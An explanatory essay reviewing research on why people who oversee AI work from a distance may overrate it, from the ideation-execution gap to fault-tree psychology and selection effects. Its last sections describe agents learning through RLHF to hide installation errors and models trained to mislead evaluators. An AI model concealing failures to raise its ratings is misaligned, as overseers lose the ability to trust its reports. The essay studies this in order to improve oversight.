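Experts have scored the same research ideas twice, first as written plans and later as finished projects. This is the closest available test of whether human overseers overrate AI work when they see less of it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24.

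The ideas and their first scores came from the same team's earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* There, expert reviewers who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each idea rated the AI's ideas more novel than the human ones, though slightly less feasible. All the ideas Si and colleagues used proposed new ways of prompting language models, which one person can test in a few months.

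Each researcher chose topics they knew and was randomly assigned an idea on one of them, without being told who had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours on the idea and handed in their code and a four-page paper. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews, four or five for each project.

### The scores before and after

These are the average scores out of 10, counting each idea once:

| | Human ideas: plan | Human ideas: result | Change | AI ideas: plan | AI ideas: result | Change |
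|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. On the overall score, the AI ideas went from 0.79 points ahead as plans to 0.56 points behind as results.

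The final ranking is much less certain. When Si and colleagues treated all 181 reviews as separate data points, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about how good human ideas are in general. When each idea counts once, none of the final differences is significant. So the AI ideas lost their lead, but the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

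The human ideas' scores hardly changed on three of the four measures, which suggests that seeing only a plan doesn't inflate scores for human and AI ideas equally. The human ideas' overall score fell, perhaps because experts hold a finished paper to a higher standard than a plan. If that standard affected both groups equally, it would explain about 0.63 points of the AI ideas' 1.98-point drop and leave 1.35 points that are specific to them.

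Scores for individual plans poorly predicted how the projects would turn out. The correlation between an idea's overall scores at the two stages was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement, the correlation for AI ideas was −0.32, which suggests that more exciting plans tended to become less exciting papers. But with only 24 ideas, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.09, so that pattern may be due to chance.

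The plan reviewers were therefore poor at telling which ideas would work, whether the ideas came from humans or AI, but they showed a clear bias only when judging the AI ideas. On average, they were about right about how effective the human ideas would be.

Si and colleagues say that the drops give a clearer result than the final scores because comparing each idea with itself removes differences in quality between ideas. That would help only if good plans tended to become good projects, and here the correlation was weak. A simpler explanation is that the gap between the AI and human drops is larger than the gap in final scores, since it adds the AI's early lead to its later deficit.

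### A confidence map that barely helped

One of the AI ideas, "Differential Confidence Mapping", was meant to stop language models from being too sure of wrong answers. The plan was to show a model many pairs of questions and ask which question in each pair it was more confident about. For example, it should be more confident about the capital of France than about the country's third-largest city. These comparisons would form a map of the model's confidence, which would be used to correct its stated confidence on new questions.

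Experts gave this plan 5.3 overall and 5.0 for expected effectiveness. The researcher who received it built the map and compared it with two simpler methods. One is to rescale the model's confidence, and the other is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree.

| | Rescaling | Asking several times | Confidence map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.814 |
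| Gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Error of the confidence scores (lower is better) | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.151 |
| Skill at choosing which questions to skip (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

These are the map's results at its best setting. It beat both simpler methods only at choosing which questions to skip. At another of the three settings, it scored 0.6 on that measure, lower than asking several times. After seeing the results, reviewers gave the project 2.3 both overall and for effectiveness, on a scale where 3 means that a method is mostly no better than existing ones. They still thought the idea was original, and their novelty score rose slightly, from 6.0 to 6.3.

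The weak results may come from a step the plan left open. The plan called for using the map to adjust the model's confidence but only suggested how this might be done. The researcher subtracted e^(−αd) from the confidence, where d is the distance from a new question to the nearest one on the map and α is about 1,000. At a distance of just 0.01, this subtracts less than 0.0001, so the map hardly changes the confidence unless a new question is very close to one already on the map. The plan's reviewers couldn't have checked this formula because it hadn't been chosen yet, and a different one might have worked better.

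Plans can also look worse than their results. One human idea was to make a chatbot act as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge by having several copies of a language model sort the questions and filter the answers. Experts gave it 4.0 for expected effectiveness as a plan and 7.0 as a finished project.

### What reviewers noticed the second time

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by topic to see what had changed. Reviewers of the plans mostly had to guess whether a method would work, and some assumed in their scores that it would. One called the outcome of an AI idea "pretty hard to predict" but thought the idea would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects almost always considered the measured performance.

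Reviewers of the results paid more attention to how the experiments were designed. They complained about missing comparisons with existing methods, missing tests of which component mattered, high computing costs and methods that might not work elsewhere. Reviewers of the plans had almost entirely overlooked these problems.

The plan reviewers missed some faults because the work was unfinished, but they could have found others by checking the plans. One AI idea was meant to shorten the material a model must keep in view while it writes a summary. It had the model re-rate every piece of that material after each 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) of output. A reviewer of the finished project criticised how much computation it needed, which an expert could have predicted from the re-rating step. Another AI plan relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

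Although these reviewers were experts in the field, they overrated the AI plans by between one and two points on a ten-point scale when they hadn't seen the results.

### Other explanations for the drop

The researchers who carried out the ideas might have made them worse. Si and colleagues banned substantial changes to the proposed methods and reviewed every change the researchers wanted to make. The researchers made an average of 2.9 changes to each human idea and 3.1 to each AI idea, all to experimental details such as which datasets or models to use. The second group of reviewers rated the two sets of projects almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

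One type of change affected only AI ideas. In six of them, the researchers replaced planned evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, with AI judges to save time and money. For one of these ideas, a plan reviewer had said that the native speakers could be a major contribution, and a later reviewer complained that they were missing. But without those six ideas, AI ideas still drop by 2.01 points overall. I'd also count proposing an evaluation that researchers can't afford as a weakness of a plan, because the plan can get points for work that nobody will do.

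The researchers with AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, while the other group spent 113 on theirs. They may have put in less effort, or the ideas may have reached a dead end sooner. They were slightly more familiar with their topics, so a lack of knowledge is an unlikely cause.

Different reviewers scored the two stages, although about a third of the second group had also reviewed plans in the earlier study. If the second group was stricter overall, it should have marked down both sets of ideas. Strictness could explain the difference between the sets only if it applied to AI ideas in particular, which seems unlikely because people had written up all the projects and the reviewers didn't know where the ideas came from.

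Reviewers' disappointment with the results may have lowered the other scores they gave, however. The AI ideas lost about a point for novelty, even though running an experiment doesn't make an idea less original. The reviewers may have found similar earlier work, or they may have lowered all of a project's scores because it failed. Changes in the novelty and overall scores correlated at 0.81, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

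The way the AI ideas were picked may also explain part of the drop. An AI agent can write many ideas and submit only those that an automatic ranker scores highest. If that happened here, and the ranker saw only the proposals, it could have favoured ideas that look good on paper. The drop might then be smaller for a typical AI idea, but it would still be a problem for an overseer who receives only the agent's top picks.

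### Has the gap narrowed with newer models?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, so the size of the gap may be different for current models. Several 2026 studies test newer models, but they don't show whether the gap has narrowed, because some have reviewers judge plans that nobody carries out and others carry out ideas that experts hadn't scored beforehand.

In one study of plans, experts were harder on AI than experts had been in the earlier work. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven reviewers to score 96 proposals from six language models and 96 research papers from 2026, without telling them which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. Proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution,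 but reviewers thought they were less likely to succeed.

Experts may have learned to look past a well-presented plan. But published papers are also harder to beat than new ideas, and the reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written. Lawyers and law students gave lower marks to documents they believed AI had written, and researchers may do the same. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the low scores could be accurate or too harsh.

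AI judges seem to favor AI plans more than human judges do. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), a human panel preferred the human-written proposal in five of eight projects, while AI reviewers preferred the AI proposal in all eight. Without results from the projects, we can't tell which group chose better.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, tested whether a judge who reads only the text of an idea might prefer an untested version of it. They used 26 pairs, each containing an idea its authors had carried out and a rewrite nobody had tried. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs. Letting the judge look up other sources didn't prevent this.

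Studies that carry out newer models' ideas show that some work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), AI systems ran 50 ideas from each of Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The best idea from each model could beat the original solution, but the best of 50 is a poor guide to the typical idea. In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026), newer models' proposed changes scored 0.84 to 0.96 for one kind of novelty but only 0.22 to 0.28 for value, which depended on whether the research process kept each change. This resembles the old pattern of original ideas with disappointing results, but novelty and value are different measures, and a high novelty score doesn't mean anyone expected the change to work.

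*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) comes closer to a before-and-after test. Six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read new research papers and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, they set a threshold for the result and estimated the probability of passing it. Other AI systems then attempted all the experiments.

Four of the models overestimated how often their own planned experiments would pass, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated it. Half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still produced informative evidence, usually against the agent's hypothesis. AI reviewers made these judgments, and Kanke had no human researchers for comparison.

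Kanke also tested whether more background improves forecasts. A fresh copy of each model received only the original paper and the descriptions of the proposed experiments, without the code, the literature searches or the agent's reasoning. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the agent's. But each description had to be complete enough for another system to run the experiment, so the fresh copy may not have missed much that mattered. The plan for the confidence map was far less complete, since it didn't specify how the map would correct anything.

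## Why would missing detail raise a rating instead of only making it less certain?

An overseer who sees only part of the work doesn't have to overrate it. If they know how often such work goes wrong, they can allow for the faults they can't see.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and the result is sound only if all ten are right. Each step has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, so the chance that the result is sound is 0.97^10, or 74%. An overseer who sees four of the steps and counts only those would put the chance at 0.97^4, or 89%, which is 15 points too high. They would get the correct 74% if they also applied the 97% to each of the six steps they can't see.

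Confirming that all four visible steps are right justifies a higher figure, but only 0.97^6, or 83%, because the other six are still unchecked. An overseer who forgets about those six will say 100%.

The overseer who estimates a 74% success rate still can't tell which 26 of every 100 tasks failed. So missing detail makes it harder to tell good work from bad, but it biases the estimate only if the overseer fails to allow for what is missing.

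An overseer with unbiased estimates can still make lopsided decisions. If they approve any task that is more likely than not to be sound, they will approve all 100 of these tasks. Only 74 are sound, so they overrate the batch by 26 points. If each task had 30 steps, the chance of a sound result would be 40%, and the same overseer would reject every task and underrate the batch by 40 points. Their estimates are correct in both cases, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that an overseer is too optimistic.

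### Forgetting what isn't on the list

Experiments from the 1970s suggest that people make very little allowance for what a description leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012) showed people diagrams that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. One group of students saw a tree with six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) plus a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. Everyone read that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility, then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

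The same three researchers give the numbers in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Students with the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 7.8% to "other". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "other", but they attributed only 14.0% to it.

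That is close to what they would have put if they had ignored the missing branches completely. If you delete the three branches from the full-tree answers and scale the rest up to 100%, "other" comes to 12.8%. The same calculation works for the other groups, including one of professional car mechanics:

| Group and missing branches | "Other" if they ignored what was missing | What they put | "Other" if they fully allowed for it |
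|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, yet Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. By these figures they did somewhat better, making about a third of the correction they needed, while students with the same tree made almost none. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the difference may be due to chance.

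A second study comes closer to measuring how reliable people think a car is, rather than how they divide up the blame for breakdowns. People who saw a tree with some causes left out also thought the car was less likely to fail to start, which is what we would expect if missing detail raises ratings.

Psychologists have disagreed about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, set out to separate three explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. Each would mean something different for an overseer of AI work:

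- **Availability:** people don't think of the missing causes. A list of possible faults should then help.
- **Ambiguity:** people file a missing cause under a branch that is still there, for example by counting an ignition fault as an engine problem. They haven't forgotten the fault, so their overall estimate needn't be too favourable.
- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. This is sensible with a repair manual but risky with an agent's report on its own work, given the false claims that Yang and colleagues found in such reports.

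*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers a more general explanation. It proposes that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems, and people judge the probability of A rather than B to be s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Splitting a description into its parts tends to increase its total support. This fits another result from Fischhoff and colleagues, in which people judged a branch of the fault tree more important when it was split.

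Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer reads an agent's report and feels 8 units of support for "the work is sound" and 2 for "the work is flawed", so they put the chance that it's sound at 80%. Then someone spells out what "flawed" could mean: the agent missed a requirement, broke something else, opened a security hole or made some other mistake. If each of these gets 1 unit, the total for "flawed" is 4, and the overseer's estimate that the work is sound drops to 8/12, or 67%, even though they have learned nothing new about the work.

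But the theory also predicts that more detail can raise a rating. If the report spells out what went well (the agent merged the code, ran the tests and updated the documentation), support for "sound" might rise from 8 to 12, and the estimate to 12/14, or 86%. The effect depends on whether the detail brings successes or failures to mind, and an agent's report on its own work is likely to contain more of the successes.

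Tversky and Koehler also found that splitting has a weaker effect when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities, so it might help to ask an overseer how many of 100 similar tasks would turn out sound. This probably wouldn't remove the effect entirely, because the students in the fault-tree study were already asked about 100 failures and still neglected the missing branches.

### Being too sure isn't the same as being too favourable

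People also do a poor job of giving vaguer answers when they know less. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they think is 98% likely to contain some quantity, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%. In one case, seven well-known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did.

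This is overconfidence, which people easily confuse with overrating. An engineer whose range is too narrow may have placed it too high or too low. Likewise, an overseer who reads a two-line summary may feel certain that the work is bad. Overconfidence makes overseers less likely to ask to see more, but it doesn't in itself raise or lower their rating.

Memory can raise or lower a rating. People tend to judge something as common if examples come easily to mind. Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters to estimate how many Americans die each year of various causes. The respondents put deaths from tornadoes, which make the news, at 564, when the real number was about 99. They put deaths from diabetes, which mostly doesn't make the news, at 1,476, when the real number was about 39,000.

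An overseer who has read a lot about lawyers citing cases that AI invented may expect too many invented citations, while never considering that a chatbot might have failed to ask the client for an essential fact. They would underrate work where the main risk is dramatic, like the first, and overrate work where it is dull, like the second. The net effect on their ratings depends on which faults are common.

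### Thinking you know how it works

People may also underestimate hidden faults because they think they understand the work better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study, describes their method. Participants saw examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as how a zipper or a can opener works. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

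People rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. They had overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers have reported this overestimate in experts as well as novices.

In 2010, Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and Jeffrey Zemla linked the illusion to abstract thinking, which could connect distance to overrating. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) describes two of the 2010 experiments. In one, the illusion was smaller when people rated how well they understood how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work than when they rated how well they understood how the pen works. In the other, participants first explained either why or how they do things like driving a car or getting dressed. Explaining why is meant to make people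 think more abstractly than explaining how. The type of explanation changed the size of the illusion but had no effect on people's initial ratings.

That last result matters a lot here. The illusion is the drop from the first rating to the second. If both groups started at the same level, the group with the larger illusion must have ended up lower, after trying and failing to explain. The abstract thinkers weren't more confident to begin with. An overseer who reads a summary and approves the work has only made the first kind of judgment, so this experiment gives no reason to expect a higher rating from them. (Studies of whether abstract thinking changes moral judgments have also had inconsistent results.)

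Zemla and Corral's own experiments did find a difference in people's first ratings. They asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices, including a car, a stapler and an air fryer. Half saw a photo of each whole device, and half saw a photo with its parts exposed. The students who saw the whole devices rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.22 for those who saw the parts. The whole-device group gave higher ratings for every device except the spray bottle.

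This is a fair comparison of two levels of view because both groups answered the same question about the same devices. Rozenblit and Keil had found what looks like the opposite result, that people felt they understood a device better when more of its parts were visible. But devices with mostly visible parts, such as bicycles, also tend to have fewer parts, so they may actually be easier to understand.

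It is less clear why seeing the parts lowered ratings. Zemla and Corral think that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works, and that seeing the parts reminds them of the difference. But the students may have seen a part they didn't recognise and sensibly lowered their rating. To rule this out, a second experiment with 381 students used no photos. Instead, some students answered true-or-false questions about mechanisms unrelated to the devices, such as how scars heal. Their ratings averaged 4.84, compared with 5.10 for students who answered questions about what things are for and 5.11 for students who answered none. The reminder about mechanisms lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point, while the photos of parts had lowered them by more than a point, so much of the effect in the first experiment could come from what people saw in the photos. Even the quarter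 of a point may not come from thinking about mechanisms, since the mechanism questions were harder and could have made people less confident.

Feeling that you understand a piece of work is also different from thinking it's good. Someone who reads "migrated the database and updated the tests" may feel they know what the agent did, and so not look for a fault. But they could equally feel that they understand the work and think it's poor. Feeling lost doesn't always lower a rating either. In the study by Schneiders and colleagues, lay readers preferred legal advice that was harder to read. Zemla and Corral asked people how well they understood devices, but didn't ask them to judge whether the devices were any good.

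### Judging by what is visible

An overseer who can't see the steps has to judge the work some other way. Surface cues, such as fluency, length, formatting or the number of references, are always available because the overseer can see them without checking the substance. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied how people use these cues when they judge AI answers. Three researchers evaluated answers from four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat) in three rounds of ten, seven and six questions, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. Two analysts evaluated the answers themselves before reading the researchers' scores and comments.

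The evaluators tended to reward dense answers and long lists of references, even if the references were irrelevant or unreliable. They also wanted more than the question asked for. One complained that a response was "too brief", although the analysts considered it clear and complete. Answer length varied widely. On the rights of delayed bus passengers, for example, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat wrote 386. Oliveira and colleagues saw no matching difference in quality.

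The last round included questions about things that don't exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education that had supposedly changed. Gemini replied that there was no such charter, but then gave a speculative list of changes UNESCO had made in the area. None of the three evaluators objected to the list.

The study doesn't estimate how much a longer answer raises a score. It had only three evaluators, all members of the research team, and it didn't vary the length of an answer while keeping the content the same. The evaluators were also inconsistent, which looks like noise as much as bias. They sometimes gave low scores to correct answers with credible sources, and their relevance scores for one question about train times ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. Work by Mark Steyvers and others, which Oliveira and colleagues cite, may be better evidence on length. In that work, people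 trusted longer answers more, even if those answers were less accurate.

Adding uninformative material can raise people's confidence in other settings too. Zemla and Corral mention an experiment in which people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane. They became more confident that they could land one themselves, though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

Surface cues cause overrating only if AI work looks better than other work of the same quality. People usually need effort and some knowledge of the subject to write a fluent, well-referenced report, so readers have had good reason to treat fluency and references as signs of quality. A language model can produce both whether or not the content is right, and training that rewards appearance could make the problem worse. Readers who still judge quality by these features will then overrate AI work on average.

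Overseers who are further from the details are probably swayed more by surface cues, because they are less able to check the substance. *Plausibility as Failure* doesn't test this, because its evaluators saw each answer in full. Li found that agents' closing messages had no effect on AI judges, but those judges could always see the code.

### The best-looking of ten

Selection can cause overrating even if an overseer's scores are right on average. An agent might try ten versions of a piece of work and submit the one that looks best, or an overseer might pick the best-looking of ten candidates. The winner will probably be better than average, but it will probably also look better than it is, by chance.

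In a simple model, visible quality is V = Q + S, where Q is true quality and S is polish unrelated to quality. Q and S are measured from their averages and are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. S averages zero over all the work, so someone who takes V at face value has no overall bias.

The variance of V is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average. The best-looking piece of work therefore looks 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 units above average. Half of the variance in V comes from Q, so on average 1.09 of those units are true quality and the other 1.09 are polish.

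If closer inspection cuts the variance of S to 0.25, the variance of V falls to 1.25, and the winner looks 1.72 units above average, which is lower than before. Quality now accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in V, so the winner's true quality is 1.38 units above average, which is higher than before.

The overrating grows with the number of candidates:

| Number of candidates | From a distance: looks | From a distance: is | Up close: looks | Up close: is |
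|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.80 | 2.24 |

An overseer judging from a distance could correct for this by halving the gap between each score and the average, and would then rate the winner accurately. They would need to know how much of the variation in scores is polish, but not how many versions the agent had thrown away. They would still end up with worse work than an overseer who had looked closely, because they would pick the wrong version more often.

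In practice, better work may tend to be better polished, so people who choose by appearance will pick better work than the table suggests. But if polish varies as much as quality does, the work they pick will still look twice as far above average as it really is.

The arithmetic holds for any kind of work, but only where there is some selection. It may partly explain why AI research ideas lost their early lead over human ones. It can't explain overrating in a company where a manager sees everything an agent produces.

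### When seeing less should lower the rating, or leave it alone

An overseer who knows the real failure rate, and uses it, should have no bias. But they can only learn that 26 of every 100 tasks fail if they find out about the failures. Knowing the failure rate for a single step isn't enough, because the 74% in the ten-step example assumes that faults are independent. If an agent that gets one step wrong usually gets several wrong, the same number of faulty steps will spoil fewer tasks, and an overseer who multiplies 0.97 by itself ten times will be too harsh.

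Overseers will also be too harsh if some of the detail they miss is favorable. Suppose the agent checks its work at the end, and finds and fixes the problem in half of the tasks that would otherwise have failed. That raises the share of sound results from 74% to 87%. An overseer who doesn't know about the check will still say 74%, underrating the work by 13 percentage points. AI judges made a similar mistake with phone tasks when they saw the last screenshot but not the earlier proof that the agent had succeeded.

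Distrust can have a larger effect. An overseer who thinks each of the six unseen steps is only 90% likely to be right will estimate 0.97^4 × 0.9^6, or 47%, which is 27 points too low. Some people seem to mark down work because they think it comes from AI, as the lawyers and law students did with labelled documents. An overseer with the full record can check whether their suspicion is right.

Trivial flaws can mislead people just as polish can. A summary with clumsy wording and a broken table might describe a good analysis, and a manager who sees only the summary has little else to go on. In the selection model, the error for bad-looking work is equally large in the opposite direction. The worst-looking of ten pieces of work looks 2.18 units below average but is only 1.09 below. A company that checks only the work it accepted will find that it overrated that work, but will never learn how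 much it underrated the work it turned down.

### How much of this has anyone tested on AI work?

The fault-tree experiments, support theory and the illusion of explanatory depth all come from research on other tasks, such as explaining why a car won't start or how a zipper works. It is reasonable to expect people to neglect an agent's unseen steps in the same way, but there doesn't appear to be a direct test. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could strengthen the illusion of explanatory depth, because people may feel they know whatever they could easily ask an AI, or mistake a shallow answer for a deep one. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it on people who oversee AI work.

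Researchers have shown that surface cues and labels can each affect ratings of AI work, but in most of their tests raters could see the whole text. They haven't shown that either has more effect on people who see less.

The experiment that did vary how much of the work the judge saw, Mohammadi's simulated customer-support desk, used AI judges. Missing detail made the mid-sized model's verdicts much less accurate, but it wouldn't have made them more favourable if half the runs had been faulty and half clean. The model would then have accepted 53% of runs when it saw only the request and the reply, and 57% when it checked every step.

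## Do AI systems learn to make their work look better than it is?

Developers use overseers' ratings to train AI systems, so an overseer's limited view can change the work as well as its rating.

Developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they think is better. The developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the AI system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

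In an invented example, an agent's work is flawed on every task, but only half of its reports mention the flaw. An overseer who reads nothing but the reports approves 30% of the work when the report mentions the flaw and 80% when it doesn't. Suppose that each round of training makes a kind of report more or less common in proportion to how often the overseer approves it:

| Rounds of training | Reports that leave out the flaw | Work approved |
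|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 73% | 66% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% |

After three rounds, the work is just as bad as before, but the overseer approves 22 percentage points more of it. This can happen without the agent intending to mislead anyone. Picking the best-looking of ten finished versions also favours polish but doesn't change the agent, whereas training makes the agent favour polish in its next task too.

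### When hiding a failure earns a better rating

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out the mathematics of this problem. Let s be everything that happened during a task and o be what the overseer sees of it. Under partial observation, different versions of s can produce the same o. The overseer forms a belief about what happened, B(s′ | o), which gives a probability to each possibility s′. If G is the true value of the work, the overseer values it at the average under that belief:

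G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

The higher one piece of work's G_obs is than another's, the more likely the overseer is to prefer it. If there are unlimited comparisons and the same events always look the same to the overseer, standard RLHF learns G_obs instead of G, and so favours whatever behaviour has the highest average G_obs.

In one example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the user, and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics chips. If CUDA installs, the total is 11. If it fails and the error appears in the log, the total is −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure brings the total to −5 because the user dislikes having errors hidden.

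The overseer sees only the log. If it doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it or it hid a failure. An overseer who thinks these are equally likely values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible error. If the installation works half the time, the averages are:

| What the agent does | True value | Overseer's rating | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
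| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

RLHF selects hiding errors because that gets the highest rating, even though showing them is best for the user. RLHF would select showing them only if the overseer were more than 83% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA meant a hidden failure.

The overseer's 50% might have been a sensible belief before training, when agents sometimes did stop after the driver. After training, every log that looks like this comes from an agent that hid a failure. An overseer who knew this would value those logs at −5, and the agent would no longer gain by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the agent behaves gives ratings that are right on average. They call such knowledge unrealistic, and training makes it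 harder to get because it keeps changing the agent's behaviour.

Hiding errors is an example of what Lang and colleagues call **deceptive inflation**. The agent gets a higher rating than it would by doing what is best for the user, and the overseer overestimates its work by more on average. The other failure is **overjustification**, in which the agent does worse work to avoid looking bad, and the overseer underestimates that work by less than if the agent had done what is best for the user.

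Overjustification can happen in the same example if CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing and the overseer is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent's best choice is to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but the overseer would rate that at −4.4. Trying CUDA and showing any errors is worth −2.5, and the overseer rates it correctly. So RLHF trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because doing so proves that it isn't hiding anything. The overseer's excessive suspicion makes the agent's work worse, but doesn't lead anyone to overrate it.

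Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the highest-rated behaviour isn't best for the user and the best behaviour isn't rated highest. An average rating equals the true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so a trained agent with a higher rating and a lower true value than the best agent must be overestimated more, underestimated less, or both. The proof doesn't show how large the effect is or how often real training produces such an agent.

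Developers could try to allow for what the overseer can't see. A version of RLHF that did this found the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases. It failed when the agent hid errors half the time it tried to install CUDA. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent hid errors, so developers can't tell from the overseer's choices how much the user dislikes hidden errors.

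### An early experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human feedback makes people worse at judging its answers. The study used two small language models, far weaker than current ones, and two kinds of task.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 3,750 words, and the 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

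| Task and source of the training score | Change in approval | False acceptance before RLHF | False acceptance after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely increased in any of the three. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators judged wrong answers to the same questions in both cases. They also spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before), so carelessness doesn't explain the increase in false acceptances.

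Wen and colleagues modeled the programming score on the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. After training, some incorrect programs passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while incorrect programs from before training typically failed the first one. Programs written after training were also more tangled and so harder to check by reading. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

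The reading results are less convincing than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that it cut the passages very short during training. When they had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the passage. The model that scored the answers never saw the passage, so it couldn't tell which answers were right, and the model in training had little way to raise its score except by sounding convincing.

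Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the reading settings with full passages, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the scoring model, accuracy stayed close to chance while the training score increased. They don't count this as exploiting the score, because accuracy didn't fall, but the gap between how good the work looked and how good it was still widened.

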